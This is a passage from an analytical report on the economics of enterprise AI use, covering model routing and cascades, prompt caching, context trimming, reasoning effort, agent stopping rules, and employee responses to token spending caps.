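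These results support a weaker claim than Dausch's, because Opus 5.5 isn't really a basic model. There is less evidence for small models. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for summaries, classification, form filling and small, specific code changes, and suggests Opus for complex coding and knowledge work. Haiku 4.5, the predecessor of Haiku 5.5, scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, so small models can do some routine programming. Price is also an imperfect guide to ability. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as better than Fable 5 at many tasks, although Opus 5 cost half as much.

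*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) tested this more directly, using a fixed table, similar to Citi's guide, to choose among 14 models by task type. Across 294 test items in 21 categories, the table's choices cost about half as much as using Opus for everything. About 88% of that cost came from a single coding category, for which the table chose Fable 5.

Dausch's estimate is therefore plausible for short office tasks, if each task counts equally. It is probably too high for software engineering and long projects. A company that runs many agents probably can't move 95% of its spending to basic models without losing quality.

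### When the cheaper model costs more

OpenAI's *managing ai investments in agentic era* warns that a cheaper model "may fail, retry, or create work that needs correction". OpenAI has an interest in selling expensive models, but independent research supports the general point.

Switching to a model with a lower list price can raise costs, because some cheap models use far more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on nine sets of questions and compared the cost of every pair on each set. In 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, yet it cost $643 to run on all nine sets, against $527 for GPT-5.2. On one question about a lottery, both models answered correctly, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. A revised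 version of the paper from May 2026, which adds agent tasks, puts the share of reversals at 32%.

Switching to a cheaper model from the same supplier is more likely to save money, but it doesn't always. In the original tests, Haiku 4.5 cost less than Opus 4.6 on all nine sets, and GPT-5 Mini cost less than GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash cost more than the higher-priced Gemini 3.1 Pro on two of the nine. These comparisons don't account for how many answers were right.

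Agents can also lose the saving by taking more steps. For fifty steps, Opus 5.5 costs $1.64 and Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much. Because the context grows with each step, each step costs more than the last, and Sonnet's total reaches $1.64 after 84 steps rather than 100.

Failed attempts also add to the cost, so *The Price of Thinking* (2026) divides total cost by the number of correct answers. If the fifty-step task succeeded as often as projects on the Remote Labor Index, each success would cost $7.69 with Opus and $6.32 with Fable. With the success rates from AutomationBench, Opus would be cheaper, at $3.86 against $5.08 for Fable. Both calculations assume that recognising a failure costs nothing, which is rarely true.

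Employees' time is usually the largest cost. Fable is worth its higher price if a failed task costs the company more than:

extra cost per task ÷ difference in success rate

Fable costs 97 cents more than Opus for the fifty-step task. If its success rate were 8.9 percentage points higher than Opus's, as on AutomationBench, it would be worth using once a failure cost more than about $11, or 11 minutes of work for an employee who costs $60 an hour. The threshold would be 27 minutes with the gap on FrontierCode and about five minutes with the gap on the Remote Labor Index. Longer tasks use more tokens, which would raise all these thresholds, but finding and fixing a subtle mistake in a large piece of software can easily take hours.

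*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about difficult maths questions. Reasoning models, which were more accurate but more expensive, became the better choice on average once a mistake cost more than $0.20, or 12 seconds of that employee's time. When the paper also priced waiting at up to $5 a minute, the threshold rose to about $10. The models are old, but the large gap between the thresholds suggests that a company should also consider whether anyone is waiting for the answer.

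## Software that picks the model for each task

Yum's digital chief thinks basic models can handle up to 95% of tasks, but someone still has to recognise the other 5%. Training and default settings leave that to employees, who may prefer the expensive model anyway. Accenture's *AI is on your P&L* (2026) describes an internal system that started every new session on a mid-tier model, and reports that a large share of staff still switched to the most powerful one. A router is software that picks the model for them. Some routers predict from the request which model will be good enough. Others, called cascades, give the task to a cheaper model, check the answer, and pass the task to a more expensive model if the answer fails the check.

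### Predicting which model will be good enough

A predictive router can be a small, fast model trained on records of which larger models answered which requests correctly. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, describe one developed at Microsoft Research for agents that use outside software, for example to place a share order. It chooses among eight models at every turn, as follows:

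1. It reads the latest message, the names of the available tools and as much of the earlier conversation as fits into 512 tokens.
2. It estimates each model's probability of answering correctly.
3. If all eight will probably fail, it returns the request to the agent, which can ask the user for clarification.
4. Otherwise it picks the cheapest model whose probability is above a set threshold, or the likeliest to succeed if none is.

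Suppose the threshold is 80%, and the router gives Haiku a 60% chance of success, Sonnet 85% and Opus 95%. The router picks Sonnet. If the company raises the threshold to 90%, the router picks Opus. Switchcraft compares models by what they cost on past requests, which accounts for models that have low list prices but use a lot of tokens.

Choosing the model takes less than 17 milliseconds in 99% of cases. But nothing checks the answer, so if the prediction is wrong, the employee gets a bad answer and may not notice.

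Routers also predict less accurately when they are given too little of the conversation. A message like "yes, do the same for the other files" looks trivial but could start hours of work. Lo reports in *Auto Router v1.97* that LiteLLM, which makes routing software, raised its router's accuracy on follow-up messages from 14% to 78% by including earlier turns. The router includes three by default.

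### Trying the cheaper model first

A cascade pays for a cheap attempt and a check on every task, and for an expensive attempt only when the check rejects the cheap answer. Its expected cost per task is:

s + v + (1 − p)L

Here s is the cost of the cheap attempt, v the cost of the check, p the share of cheap answers accepted and L the cost of the expensive attempt. If s is $0.10, v is $0.02, L is $1 and p is 0.7, the expected cost is $0.42, which is 58% less than using the larger model every time. At these prices, the cascade saves money if it accepts more than 12% of the cheap answers.

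The check has to be cheap, though. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends a minute checking each answer, v rises to $1 and the expected cost rises to $1.40. Cascades therefore work best where software can do the checking, such as for code with good automated tests. They also make people wait longer when the cheap model's attempt fails.

The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes that pass the check. Suppose 5% of accepted answers contain an error that the larger model would have avoided, and each error costs $20 to fix. That adds 0.7 × 0.05 × $20 = $0.70, bringing the total to $1.12 and eliminating the saving. The cascade breaks even at an error rate of about 4%. A stricter check could help, even though it sends more work to the larger model. If it accepted only half of the cheaper model's answers and 1% of those were wrong, the total would be $0.72.

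A company's AI bill would show only the $0.42. To estimate the rest, the company has to know how often errors get through and what they cost, which is hard for most office work. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) used a banking benchmark, adapted the instructions to each model and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger one. The results leave out developers' time and depend on a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which a benchmark supplies but a company may have to build.

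### What tests of routers have found

According to *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026), FrugalGPT introduced cascades of language models in 2023, and RouteLLM followed in 2024 with a predictive router that chooses between two models.

Later comparisons have been less favorable to routers than many of the original papers. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on ten sets of questions, using 13 leading models from 2025. The best routers matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the best single model, at up to 31.7% lower cost. But several did worse than using GPT-5 for everything, and FrugalGPT struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The 31.7% figure is for the router's best setting, which a company wouldn't know in advance.

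A commercial router from OpenRouter, the model marketplace, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the router chose from its own list of models, but that list was much longer than the one the other routers used.

In a separate test of 20 small models, the leading routers did about as well as a rule that always used the best model for each set of questions. This suggests that much of the routers' benefit came from recognising broad types of work, such as maths or coding. They were poor at spotting unusual cases. When at most three of the 20 models could answer a question, two of the leading routers picked one of those models less than a quarter of the time.

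The best router also depends on how much a company cares about cost. In *LLMRouter* (2026), one method ranked first on general language tasks when only quality counted, but tenth of eleven when cost mattered most. Always using the largest model gave mediocre results at the highest price, because smaller models solved many of the problems that the largest one failed.

Switchcraft had a similar advantage on agents' requests to outside software. It was correct on 78.3% of test requests, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, and cost 59% less. But the researchers scored most requests by comparing them with a known correct version, not by running whole tasks. That is a reasonable way to train a router, but it doesn't show how often an agent would finish a long job.

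A useful way to test a router is to compare it with one that sends the same share of requests to each model at random. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* made this comparison for two of the company's own routers. The one that sorts requests by meaning did significantly better than chance, while the one that scores complexity by fixed rules did not. A company that bought the second router could have seen its costs fall by more than half, but choosing models at random would have done about as well.

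### Switching models partway through a task

Prompt caching makes routing harder for agents. The cache works only for the model that processed the text, so switching models means paying the new model's full input price for the whole history, as *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) explains.

In the fifty-step task from earlier, running on Opus 5.5, the context has reached 80,000 tokens by step 31. Of those, 78,000 are cached, and the step costs 3.4 cents. Sonnet 5.5 is half the price, but if a router sent it only this step, it would have to read all 80,000 tokens at $2 per million, and the step would cost 16.5 cents. If Sonnet instead finished the task, the savings would cover the expense of switching by Sonnet's ninth step, and the last 20 steps would cost 52 cents instead of 75.

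Switching to Haiku 5.5 for a single step can save money. At step 31, Haiku's price for new text is half of Opus's price for cached text, so the step would cost less than a cent. Once the context is long enough for Haiku's higher rate to apply, switching for one step costs more than staying with Opus.

Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, derive a general rule that switching models for one step saves money only if the cheaper model's full input price is below the expensive model's cached price. They recalculated the cost of 600 coding-agent runs in which 98.6% of input tokens could come from the cache, with cached text priced at a tenth of the expensive model's list price. Switching to a model priced at 5% of that list price saved up to 14.7%, but switching to one priced at 20% increased the bill, even though its list price was 80% lower. The calculation assumes almost perfect caching,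 and the penalty for switching would be smaller if the cache often failed anyway.

Many published savings figures don't account for this. Kumar and Pandey point to AgentRouter, which reported a 71.8% saving on tasks of 4 to 12 steps but gave only the models' output prices. Such a saving is unlikely to hold for long coding tasks, where most tokens are input.

Switching can still be worthwhile. When Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues included caching in their tests, choosing the model at every turn worked better than the alternatives. Favouring the current model cost 7.3% more for similar accuracy, and choosing once at the start was 5.7 percentage points less accurate. This is probably because their tasks were shorter than the coding runs, which typically took 60 to 134 turns, so each switch lost less cached text.

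Another solution is to switch models early in a task. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) has a cheap model work on a software problem for three turns. A second, smaller model then reads that work and estimates whether the cheap model will succeed. If the chances are poor, an expensive model starts again from the original request. The early turns help because it's often unclear from a bug report whether the problem is a typo or a fault running through several parts of the program.

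With one pair of models, this router scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means matching the expensive model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. A version that used only the request scored about 0.15 lower. The researchers assumed a fixed average cost for each model and didn't account for caching separately. That omission matters less here than for routers that switch repeatedly, because the expensive model never has to process the cheap one's history.

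A full cascade checks an answer only once it is finished, which works poorly for some agents. If an agent orders 1,500 shares instead of 150, a check afterwards comes too late. The system would have to check before every action that is hard to undo, which adds cost and delay.

Many coding agents avoid the problem by assigning models to fixed roles. Ten of the twelve examined in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) use more than one model, mostly to save money. Aider uses a weaker model for summaries and for the short notes describing each code change. A model that receives only the text it needs for a small job leaves the main model's cache intact. But the savings can be modest. Kumar and Pandey found that having a cheap model summarise the results of an agent's actions cost about the same overall as cutting those results short.

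### Routers on sale

Companies can buy a router instead of building one. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell tools that choose among models the customer has selected, according to the Financial Times. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues cite a reported saving of about 43.9% for an Amazon service, but without a measure of quality, it's hard to tell whether a customer would be better off.

Auto Router, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, it cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and succeeded ten percentage points less often, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). If the same differences held for the $1.64 agent task, the router would save $1.09 per task and cause one extra failure in every ten tasks. It would be worth using only if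 a failure cost less than about $11.

LiteLLM reports a better result on agent tasks. Its router and Opus 5 each solved 16 of 21, and the router cost 27% less ($14.34 against $19.74). With so few tasks, the test could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in success rate. LiteLLM's *Auto Router* page reports a larger test of 8,399 questions, in which the router was 74.5% cheaper but achieved only 87.3% of frontier quality.

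The same page reports savings of 51.1% in live use, or $12,249 over four months for more than 450 users. That is less than $7 per user per month, so a few extra errors per person could cancel out the savings. LiteLLM also compared answers on live traffic and judged the router's at least as good in 88.1% of 143 cases and worse in the rest.

### AT&T's 56%

The best-known company result comes from AT&T. In August 2026, The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* reported on an interview in which Mark Austin, a vice-president who oversees employees' use of AI, said that the cost of some advanced tasks, such as coding, fell by as much as 56% after AT&T began using LiteLLM, while quality fell by 2%.

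Gergely quotes the passage correctly but overstates it in the introduction, saying that AT&T cut its AI bill by 56%. Austin made a much narrower claim, qualified by "as much as" and "some", and the average saving could be far smaller.

AT&T gives a larger number. In *The Tokenomics Equation*, Markus (2026), the company's chief data and AI officer, writes that its router is reducing costs by "as much as 90%" and has saved millions. But in Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*, Markus attributes savings of 80% to 90% to replacing closed models with open ones in certain applications. The 90% therefore probably describes applications that moved to a cheaper model altogether, which doesn't require a router. One such application is the analysis of customer calls, which AT&T now does entirely with open models.

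AT&T's router seems well designed for agents. Austin explains in Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy* that AT&T built its own router, which runs inside LiteLLM's software, because most ready-made routers ignore caching. AT&T's router can change models during a session, but it takes into account that cached text costs a tenth as much as uncached text, so staying with the premium model may be cheaper in a long coding session.

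The 2% is harder to assess because neither interview explains how AT&T measured it. Austin told Fierce Network that AT&T scores routing decisions on thousands of benchmark tasks, so the figure may come from those scores. If it means two more failures per hundred tasks, and the full 56% saving applied to a $1.64 task, routing would save money as long as each extra failure cost less than about $46. That is a much better trade than Cloudflare's. If the 2% refers to an average quality score, a few serious errors could be averaged in with many answers that were just as good as before.

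AT&T's total costs are stronger evidence that its overall approach works. Austin says the company's daily use rose from about 8 billion tokens last year to more than 45 billion, while costs stayed relatively flat. That implies the average cost per token fell by roughly 80%. Routing explains only part of that drop, since AT&T also moved older applications to open models and market prices were falling. The company plans to raise open models' share of employees' queries from 40% to between 60% and 70%, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026).

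### Accenture's AI Token Navigator

Accenture uses routing internally and sells it to clients. One of its internal platforms processes about 8.7 trillion tokens a week and sends each task to a suitable model, at roughly one-sixth of what frontier models would cost. Estrada (2026) reports in *CFOs are hitting a 'cost wall' on AI* that Accenture developed a routing system called the AI Token Navigator to manage this volume.

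Accenture's descriptions of the Navigator don't quite match, so it is unclear whether the product clients can buy is the system behind the one-sixth figure. In the July launch announcement, Accenture (2026) presents the Navigator as a set of seven tools for clients. Two of them route requests. Model Engine chooses between open-weight models and ones that a supplier runs, and Control Plane also enforces budgets. The other five do things such as finding waste, monitoring spending and training staff. By late August, Accenture was listing Model Engine separately from the Navigator.

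That figure is also relative to sending everything to frontier models, so it overstates the saving for a company that already uses cheaper ones. The saving isn't due to routing alone, because the platform runs on computers that Accenture owns.

The number is plausible if few tokens go to frontier models. Accenture estimates that 10% to 20% of business tasks need frontier or near-frontier ability. If 10% of the platform's tokens went to frontier models, the rest would have to cost about 7% of the frontier price per token, which is possible with open-weight models. At 20%, the frontier models alone would cost more than a sixth of the comparison bill, so the platform must either send them less than 20% of its tokens or pay less than the frontier price for some of the harder work.

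Accenture published the one-sixth figure without any measure of quality. Like the $0.42 in the cascade example, the figure leaves out the cost of errors, so it can't show whether routing saved the company money overall.

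## Doing the same task with fewer tokens

Even with a well-chosen model, an agent may read far more than its task requires. Without changing the model, a company can give the agent less to read, pay less for text it has already read, or stop it sooner. But the number of tokens is a poor guide to the savings, and some methods cut tokens while raising the bill.

### Keeping text out of the context

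At Docusign, every engineer uses AI tools, and AI initiates 75% of the code they develop. The company's technology chief, Sagnik Nandy, told Kell that the coding agents drew on Docusign's entire code base before starting a task. "That's a lot of tokens, because you're trying to read everything," Nandy said. Docusign changed the default so that agents pull in only the context relevant to the task, and token use fell by almost 50%.

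"Everything" is probably an exaggeration, since a large company's code is unlikely to fit into a model's context. But a drop of that size is plausible, because at every later step the model rereads whatever the agent loaded at the start. Suppose a fifty-step task starts with 100,000 tokens of context and each step adds 2,000. The model reads 7.45 million tokens in total, and cutting the starting context to 25,000 would reduce that by about half. Kell's article doesn't say how much money Docusign saved or whether the agents' work got better or worse.

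Experimental evidence supports starting with less code in the prompt. For *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran open models as coding agents more than 20,000 times. When they put up to 1,000 lines of relevant code in the prompt, the agents searched and read 18% to 34% less, but the runs cost 33% to 42% more and the agents didn't fix measurably more bugs. Runs given just three likely functions cost between 12% less and 5% more than runs given no code.

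An agent that gets too little information may run more commands to find the rest. In the same study, cutting long outputs short before they reached the model raised costs by 4%, because agents ran 60 commands instead of 52. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026) reports that rewriting code more compactly cut input tokens by about 42%, but the agent's success rate fell by 12%.

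Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, compressed the output of the commands that Claude Code runs. Their most aggressive setup removed 38.4% of those tokens, yet the bill rose by 6.8%. Command output and similar results accounted for only 3.3% of the cost, against 75% for the agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions. That split is partly because the tasks were short, averaging about 4.5 turns. In the earlier fifty-step example, the 20,000 starting tokens make up 83% of what the model reads over the first five steps but 29% over all fifty. Compression also caused some errors without any warning. In one case, a compressor regrouped search results that the agent then passed to a counting command, which gave the wrong number.

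Tool descriptions are safer to cut. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent received descriptions of 23 tools at every step, while no software project needed more than seven. Removing the irrelevant ones in Claude Code saved 13% with Sonnet 5 and 18% with Opus 4.8, and success rates fell by half a percentage point or less. The software always keeps the basic tools for running commands and editing files, and it periodically restores the full list in case it has removed a useful one.

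### What prompt caching saves

With prompt caching, the supplier temporarily stores the results of processing a stretch of text. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the supplier charges much less than the ordinary input price for that part. Storing the text (a "write") costs more than ordinary input.

The table gives current prices in dollars per million tokens, from Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Short storage lasts five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. Long storage lasts one hour at Anthropic and 12 hours at OpenAI. The last two columns show the cost at these prices for the fifty-step task, in which the model reads 3.45 million tokens.

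| Model | New input | Write, short | Write, long | Read | Task without caching | Task with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 | $6.25 | $10 | $0.50 | $17.25 | $2.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $8 | $0.20 | $13.80 | $1.26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $16 | $0.20 | $27.60 | $1.85 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 | $20 | $0.40 | $27.60 | $2.51 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $2.50 | $5 | $0.10 | $6.90 | $0.63 |

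On Opus 4.6, writes cost 1.25 times the normal input price and reads cost a tenth of it. With 118,000 new tokens (20,000 at the start and 2,000 from each of the next 49 steps) and 3.332 million repeats, the input costs:

0.118 × $6.25 + 3.332 × $0.50 = $2.40

That is 86% less than $17.25. The calculation assumes that the cache starts empty, that the agent only adds text to the end of its context, and that each step begins before the cached text expires. It also excludes the model's output, which at 500 tokens per step would add 63 cents and bring the total to $3.03. That is slightly more than the earlier figure of $2.88, which excluded the extra charge for cache writes.

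### What causes a cache miss

A cache miss occurs when the start of a request doesn't match the stored text exactly. Everything after the first difference counts as new, so a program that puts the current time at the top of each prompt gets almost no benefit from caching. With Anthropic's models, changing a tool's description normally invalidates the whole cache. Turning web search on or off, or switching to fast mode, invalidates everything except the tool descriptions. Changing the reasoning effort partway through a conversation can also cause a miss. Switching models causes one too, which is why some routers save less than advertised.

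Stored text also expires. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes, and each request that uses the text restarts that period. The five minutes run from the start of the request, so if the model takes four minutes to answer, the employee has about one minute to send the next request before the text expires.

If the employee takes a ten-minute break before step 31 of the example task on Opus 4.6, the model has to process and store 78,000 old tokens again. This adds 45 cents, almost a fifth of the task's input cost. One-hour storage would add 44 cents over the whole task, so with one such break the two options cost about the same. On OpenAI's models, the standard storage time of 30 minutes would cover the break.

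Caches aren't shared between companies. On Anthropic's own API, they also aren't shared between the workspaces into which a customer can divide its account, so two teams in different workspaces each pay to cache the same instructions.

### Deleting and summarising old steps

Many agents shorten their history once it gets long, by deleting old material or replacing it with a summary. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites a record of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions. The sessions whose history needed shortening accounted for 44% of all tokens, and the median cut removed 73% of the context.

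A model's context has a maximum size, so an agent sometimes has to shorten it. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) found in tests of small models that summarising didn't reduce total token use, but it let agents continue with tasks they would otherwise have abandoned for lack of room. The cost per solved task fell by 13%.

As a way of saving money, shortening the history conflicts with caching. Deleting text from the middle of the context saves the cost of rereading it, but the model has to process everything after the gap as new. Yang and colleagues derive a rule for when deletion pays, where the read price is a fraction of the normal input price:

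remaining steps × read price × tokens removed > (1 − read price) × cached tokens after the gap

Suppose the software deletes the text added by the first ten steps of the example task, 20,000 tokens, just before step 26. Another 28,000 cached tokens follow the deleted text. With reads at a tenth of the normal price, the deletion saves money if at least 13 steps remain, and 25 do. On Opus 5.5, where reads cost a twentieth, at least 27 steps would have to remain, so the deletion would increase the bill. Suppliers' cuts to the price of cached text have therefore made deletion less attractive. Both thresholds would be higher if the rule included the extra charge for writes.

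Frequent deletion is much more expensive. If the software kept only the latest ten steps and deleted the oldest at each new step, the model would read 1.89 million tokens in the example task, 45% fewer. But the input cost on Opus 4.6 would rise from $2.40 to $5.66, because from step 12 onwards the model would process half its context as new text every time.

Yang and colleagues measured a similar effect. Hiding all but the latest ten command outputs raised costs by 116% and 87% for two models when cached text cost a tenth of the normal price. Without that discount, the same method saved 19% and 25%. The agents' success rates barely changed. None of the 33 combinations of method, model and agent software stayed cheaper than leaving the context alone across the whole range of current prices. The researchers ran open models on their own machines and calculated costs by applying suppliers' prices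 to the records, so frontier models might behave differently.

Other studies have found savings, mainly when software shortens the context less often. Satish and colleagues cleared old tool results only once the context had passed a set size. This cut one model's costs on a set of real software bugs by 29% and hardly changed its success rate. Clearing results after every step saved only 5%. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports lower costs across several models and benchmarks, with spending on cached reads falling from 43 to 9 cents per task.

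Summaries carry more risk for quality, since they have to leave something out and the agent may need it later. In the tests by Satish and colleagues, summarising removed about as many tokens as clearing old results, but the success rate dropped by 11 percentage points. Yang and colleagues found that when cached text was cheap, summarising saved money for only one of three models, and the share of tasks that model solved fell by 7.8 percentage points.

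### Lower reasoning effort

Many models let the customer choose how much they reason before acting. Li and colleagues compared high reasoning effort with lower settings on 277 software tasks, using five combinations of agent and model. Medium effort cut costs by 17% to 29%, but success rates fell by 1.8 to 4.7 percentage points. Low effort cut costs by 31% to 46%, and success rates fell by 3.6 to 10.3 points.

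The largest loss was with GPT-5.6 Sol, where low effort cut the cost by 44%. On an agent task that costs $1.64, the same change would save 72 cents per task and cause about one extra failure in every ten tasks. Low effort would be worth using only if a failure cost less than about $7, or seven minutes of work for an employee who costs $60 an hour. That could be true of short jobs with an obvious right answer, but rarely of a change to an important program.

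### Fewer steps and earlier stops

The number of steps an agent takes can matter more than what it reads at each one. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) found that the same task in the same setup took from 7 to 18 steps. In the running example, the agent would read 3.7 times as many tokens in 18 steps as in 7.

Much of a coding agent's avoidable work comes after it has changed the code. In tests for *FlowPlan*, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 used about two-thirds of its tokens after its first substantial edit, rereading files, inspecting its changes and running tests. FlowPlan has the agent plan its repair on a map of the possible paths through a function. Software then checks whether the edit changed the map as planned, which gives the agent a clear point to stop.

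The researchers compared this with several other methods, including one that forbids the agent to run code and one that sends a separate agent to find the fault first. The table shows results for 218 real bugs. The costs are estimates based on the study's token counts. They assume that cache reads cost a tenth of the input price, cache writes 1.25 times that price and output five times.

| Method | Model | Tokens | Estimated cost | Bugs fixed, before and after |
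|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPlan, control-flow version | Haiku 4.5 | −68% | −51% | 61.0%, 58.7% |
| FlowPlan, control-flow version | Sonnet 5 | −27% | −13% | 73.9%, 70.6% |
| No running of code | Haiku 4.5 | −29% | −27% | 61.0%, 57.3% |
| No running of code | Sonnet 5 | −44% | −38% | 73.9%, 75.2% |
| Separate search agent first | Haiku 4.5 | −15% | +6% | 61.0%, 60.1% |
| Separate search agent first | Sonnet 5 | −11% | +19% | 73.9%, 73.9% |

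In every row, the estimated cost improves by less than the token count, because most of the tokens saved were cheap cached reads. The separate search agent raises the estimated cost because it adds a lot of new text to the cache. None of the differences in success rate is statistically significant, but the researchers ran each method only once per bug, so a loss of a few percentage points could be real. Forbidding an agent to run code also seems unwise when nobody else will test the result.

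A stopping rule limits spending on agents that get stuck. Li and colleagues examined 60 tasks and found that failed runs made up 17% of the tasks but 32% of the spending. Stopping a 50-step task after step 25 saves 61% of its input cost on Opus 4.6, because later steps cost more.

However, it is hard to tell which runs will fail. Repeated error messages don't reliably show that a run is stuck in a loop, since 36 of the 50 successful runs also had them. A fixed limit on turns doesn't work well either. Failed runs averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20 on one project, but 36 and 31 on another.

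Li and colleagues therefore base the expected length on earlier successes in the same project. If a run goes on too long or keeps producing errors, a model reviews the recent steps. If it concludes that the agent is stuck, the software first tells the agent to try something else, and stops it only if the problem recurs. This saved 7.1% with Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8. The success rate rose by 1.5 points with Sonnet and fell by 1.4 with Opus. The software used the benchmark's results to identify which earlier runs had succeeded. A company would need a substitute, such as its own automated tests.

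The full system follows this rule, removes unused tools, and keeps short notes on each project, such as how to run its tests. It cut costs by 18% to 31%, after counting the cost of its own model calls, and success rates improved in four of five settings. Most projects cost more at first, while the system gathered experience, but in Claude Code all were cheaper by the sixth task. That delay would hardly matter to a company whose engineers work on the same code every day.

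### Uber's efficiency claims

In August 2026, Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said efficiency had lowered the company's cost per token even as the number of employees using frontier tools quadrupled. According to Rogelberg, Uber had improved its prompt caching, changed the default model, assessed new models for efficiency, and let engineers see their usage and hourly costs. Naga wrote that costs had fallen as adoption grew, and not "because we've restricted access".

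However, Uber had introduced its cap of $1,500 per month for each coding tool that spring, and Rogelberg doesn't report that it had been lifted. The cap is compatible with the statement about "access" if that word means who may use the tools, since a cap of that size leaves most people free to use them. But it restricts the heaviest users, so it may have contributed to any fall in the bill. It is less likely to have lowered the cost per token, unless it led employees to choose cheaper models.

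A lower cost per token also doesn't show that Uber's bill fell, because Naga did not say whether total computing use had risen or fallen. If four times as many people each used as many tokens as before, the cost per token would have to fall by 75% to keep the bill level. A smaller drop would be enough if the new users used fewer tokens than the existing ones.

Caching makes the cost per token especially misleading. On Opus 4.6, the input for a ten-step version of the example task costs 36 cents, or $1.25 per million tokens. The fifty-step version costs $2.40, but only 70 cents per million, because a larger share of its input comes from the cache. A company whose agents ran longer could report a much lower cost per token while paying more for each task. The cost per completed task would be a better measure of efficiency, but Uber's account doesn't include it.

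## How employees respond to caps

Most employees never reach their cap, but some heavy users hit theirs within days and look for ways around it. The evidence is mainly interviews, leaked messages and a few press quotations. Several surveys cover employees' use of unapproved AI, but none appears to isolate the effect of caps.

### Who reaches the limit

At many of the organisations that Huang and colleagues spoke to, most employees didn't come close to the limit. Some Apple employees have reportedly said the same about Apple's limit. This is unsurprising because AI use is so unequal. Among the JetBrains engineers whose logs Agarwal and colleagues analysed, the engineer at the 90th percentile used 4.3 times as many tokens as the median. A cap at five times the median would therefore have stopped fewer than one in ten of them.

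The heavy users at the aerospace manufacturer who spent $250 in four days averaged about $62.50 a day, or about $1,300 over a month of 21 working days. That is below Uber's cap for a single tool, so they ran out mainly because their cap was low. An Atlassian worker quoted by 404 Media in July described running out even sooner, in two or three days. That is only one person's account, and it seems to predate Atlassian's wallets, which the company described as an increase.

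At JetBrains, engineers' rankings by token use correlated at only 0.4 to 0.6 between any two weeks, while rankings based on five-week totals were much more consistent. A weekly cap like Tesla's will therefore probably restrict some people in an unusually busy week even though their use over a month is unremarkable.

Engineers can also reach their caps without doing more work. In weeks when JetBrains engineers used a newly released model, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits (saved sets of code changes). If a company leaves its cap unchanged after a model release, its engineers may therefore get less work done before they reach it.

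Much of the AI use that heavy users lose to a cap may be productive. The heaviest third of the JetBrains engineers used 79% of all tokens. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at most 36% of the tokens this group used were unrelated to how many commits the engineers made that week, compared with just over half for lighter users. The unrelated tokens weren't necessarily wasted, since research and planning may not lead to a commit.

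### Making an allowance last

The simplest way to stay under a cap is to use a cheaper model. However, many employees use the most powerful models for everything out of habit, according to The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026). Some may not realise that this costs more. Zapier, which sells automation software, reports that a third of employees who use their company's AI tools don't know the tools cost money.

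Other employees do part of their work in AI tools that aren't metered. Companies that subscribe to Microsoft 365 Enterprise get unlimited use of the standard Copilot chatbot at no extra charge. Huang and colleagues found that employees draft and organise their ideas in Copilot first, then use their metered tokens on Claude or Codex.

A better plan helps if it reduces the number of steps the agent needs. Suppose it shortens the earlier fifty-step task to forty steps. On Opus 4.6, the cost falls by about a quarter, from $3.03 to $2.24. But if the plan takes an employee who costs $60 an hour one extra minute to draft, the company spends $1 to save 79 cents. The employee still has a reason to do it, because the cap applies to tokens and not to the employee's time.

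According to Tom's Hardware's *The AI tokenmaxxing party is crashing over spiraling costs*, some developers use the "caveman" trick of telling the model to answer in clipped phrases, which reduces its output. The saving on agent tasks is probably small, because output makes up only about a fifth of the cost of the fifty-step task, and much of a coding agent's output is code and commands that can't be shortened this way.

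Employees might also save tokens for the end of the month in case something urgent comes up. This would be sensible under a hard cap, but there is no good evidence of how many people do it. The closest evidence is from a company that set a minimum instead of a cap. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device maker that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Use was low in the first half of the month and surged before the deadline. Of those who used the assistant at all, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220.

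Those employees planned their use around a monthly count. A cap gives people the opposite incentive, to hold back early. If they hold back too much, they may use up the rest on trivial tasks before the allowance resets. A manager can make this worse by treating the cap as a target. Jon Martindale, a writer at Tom's Hardware, knows developers with token limits whose employers have encouraged them to use the full amount and find new ways to do so.

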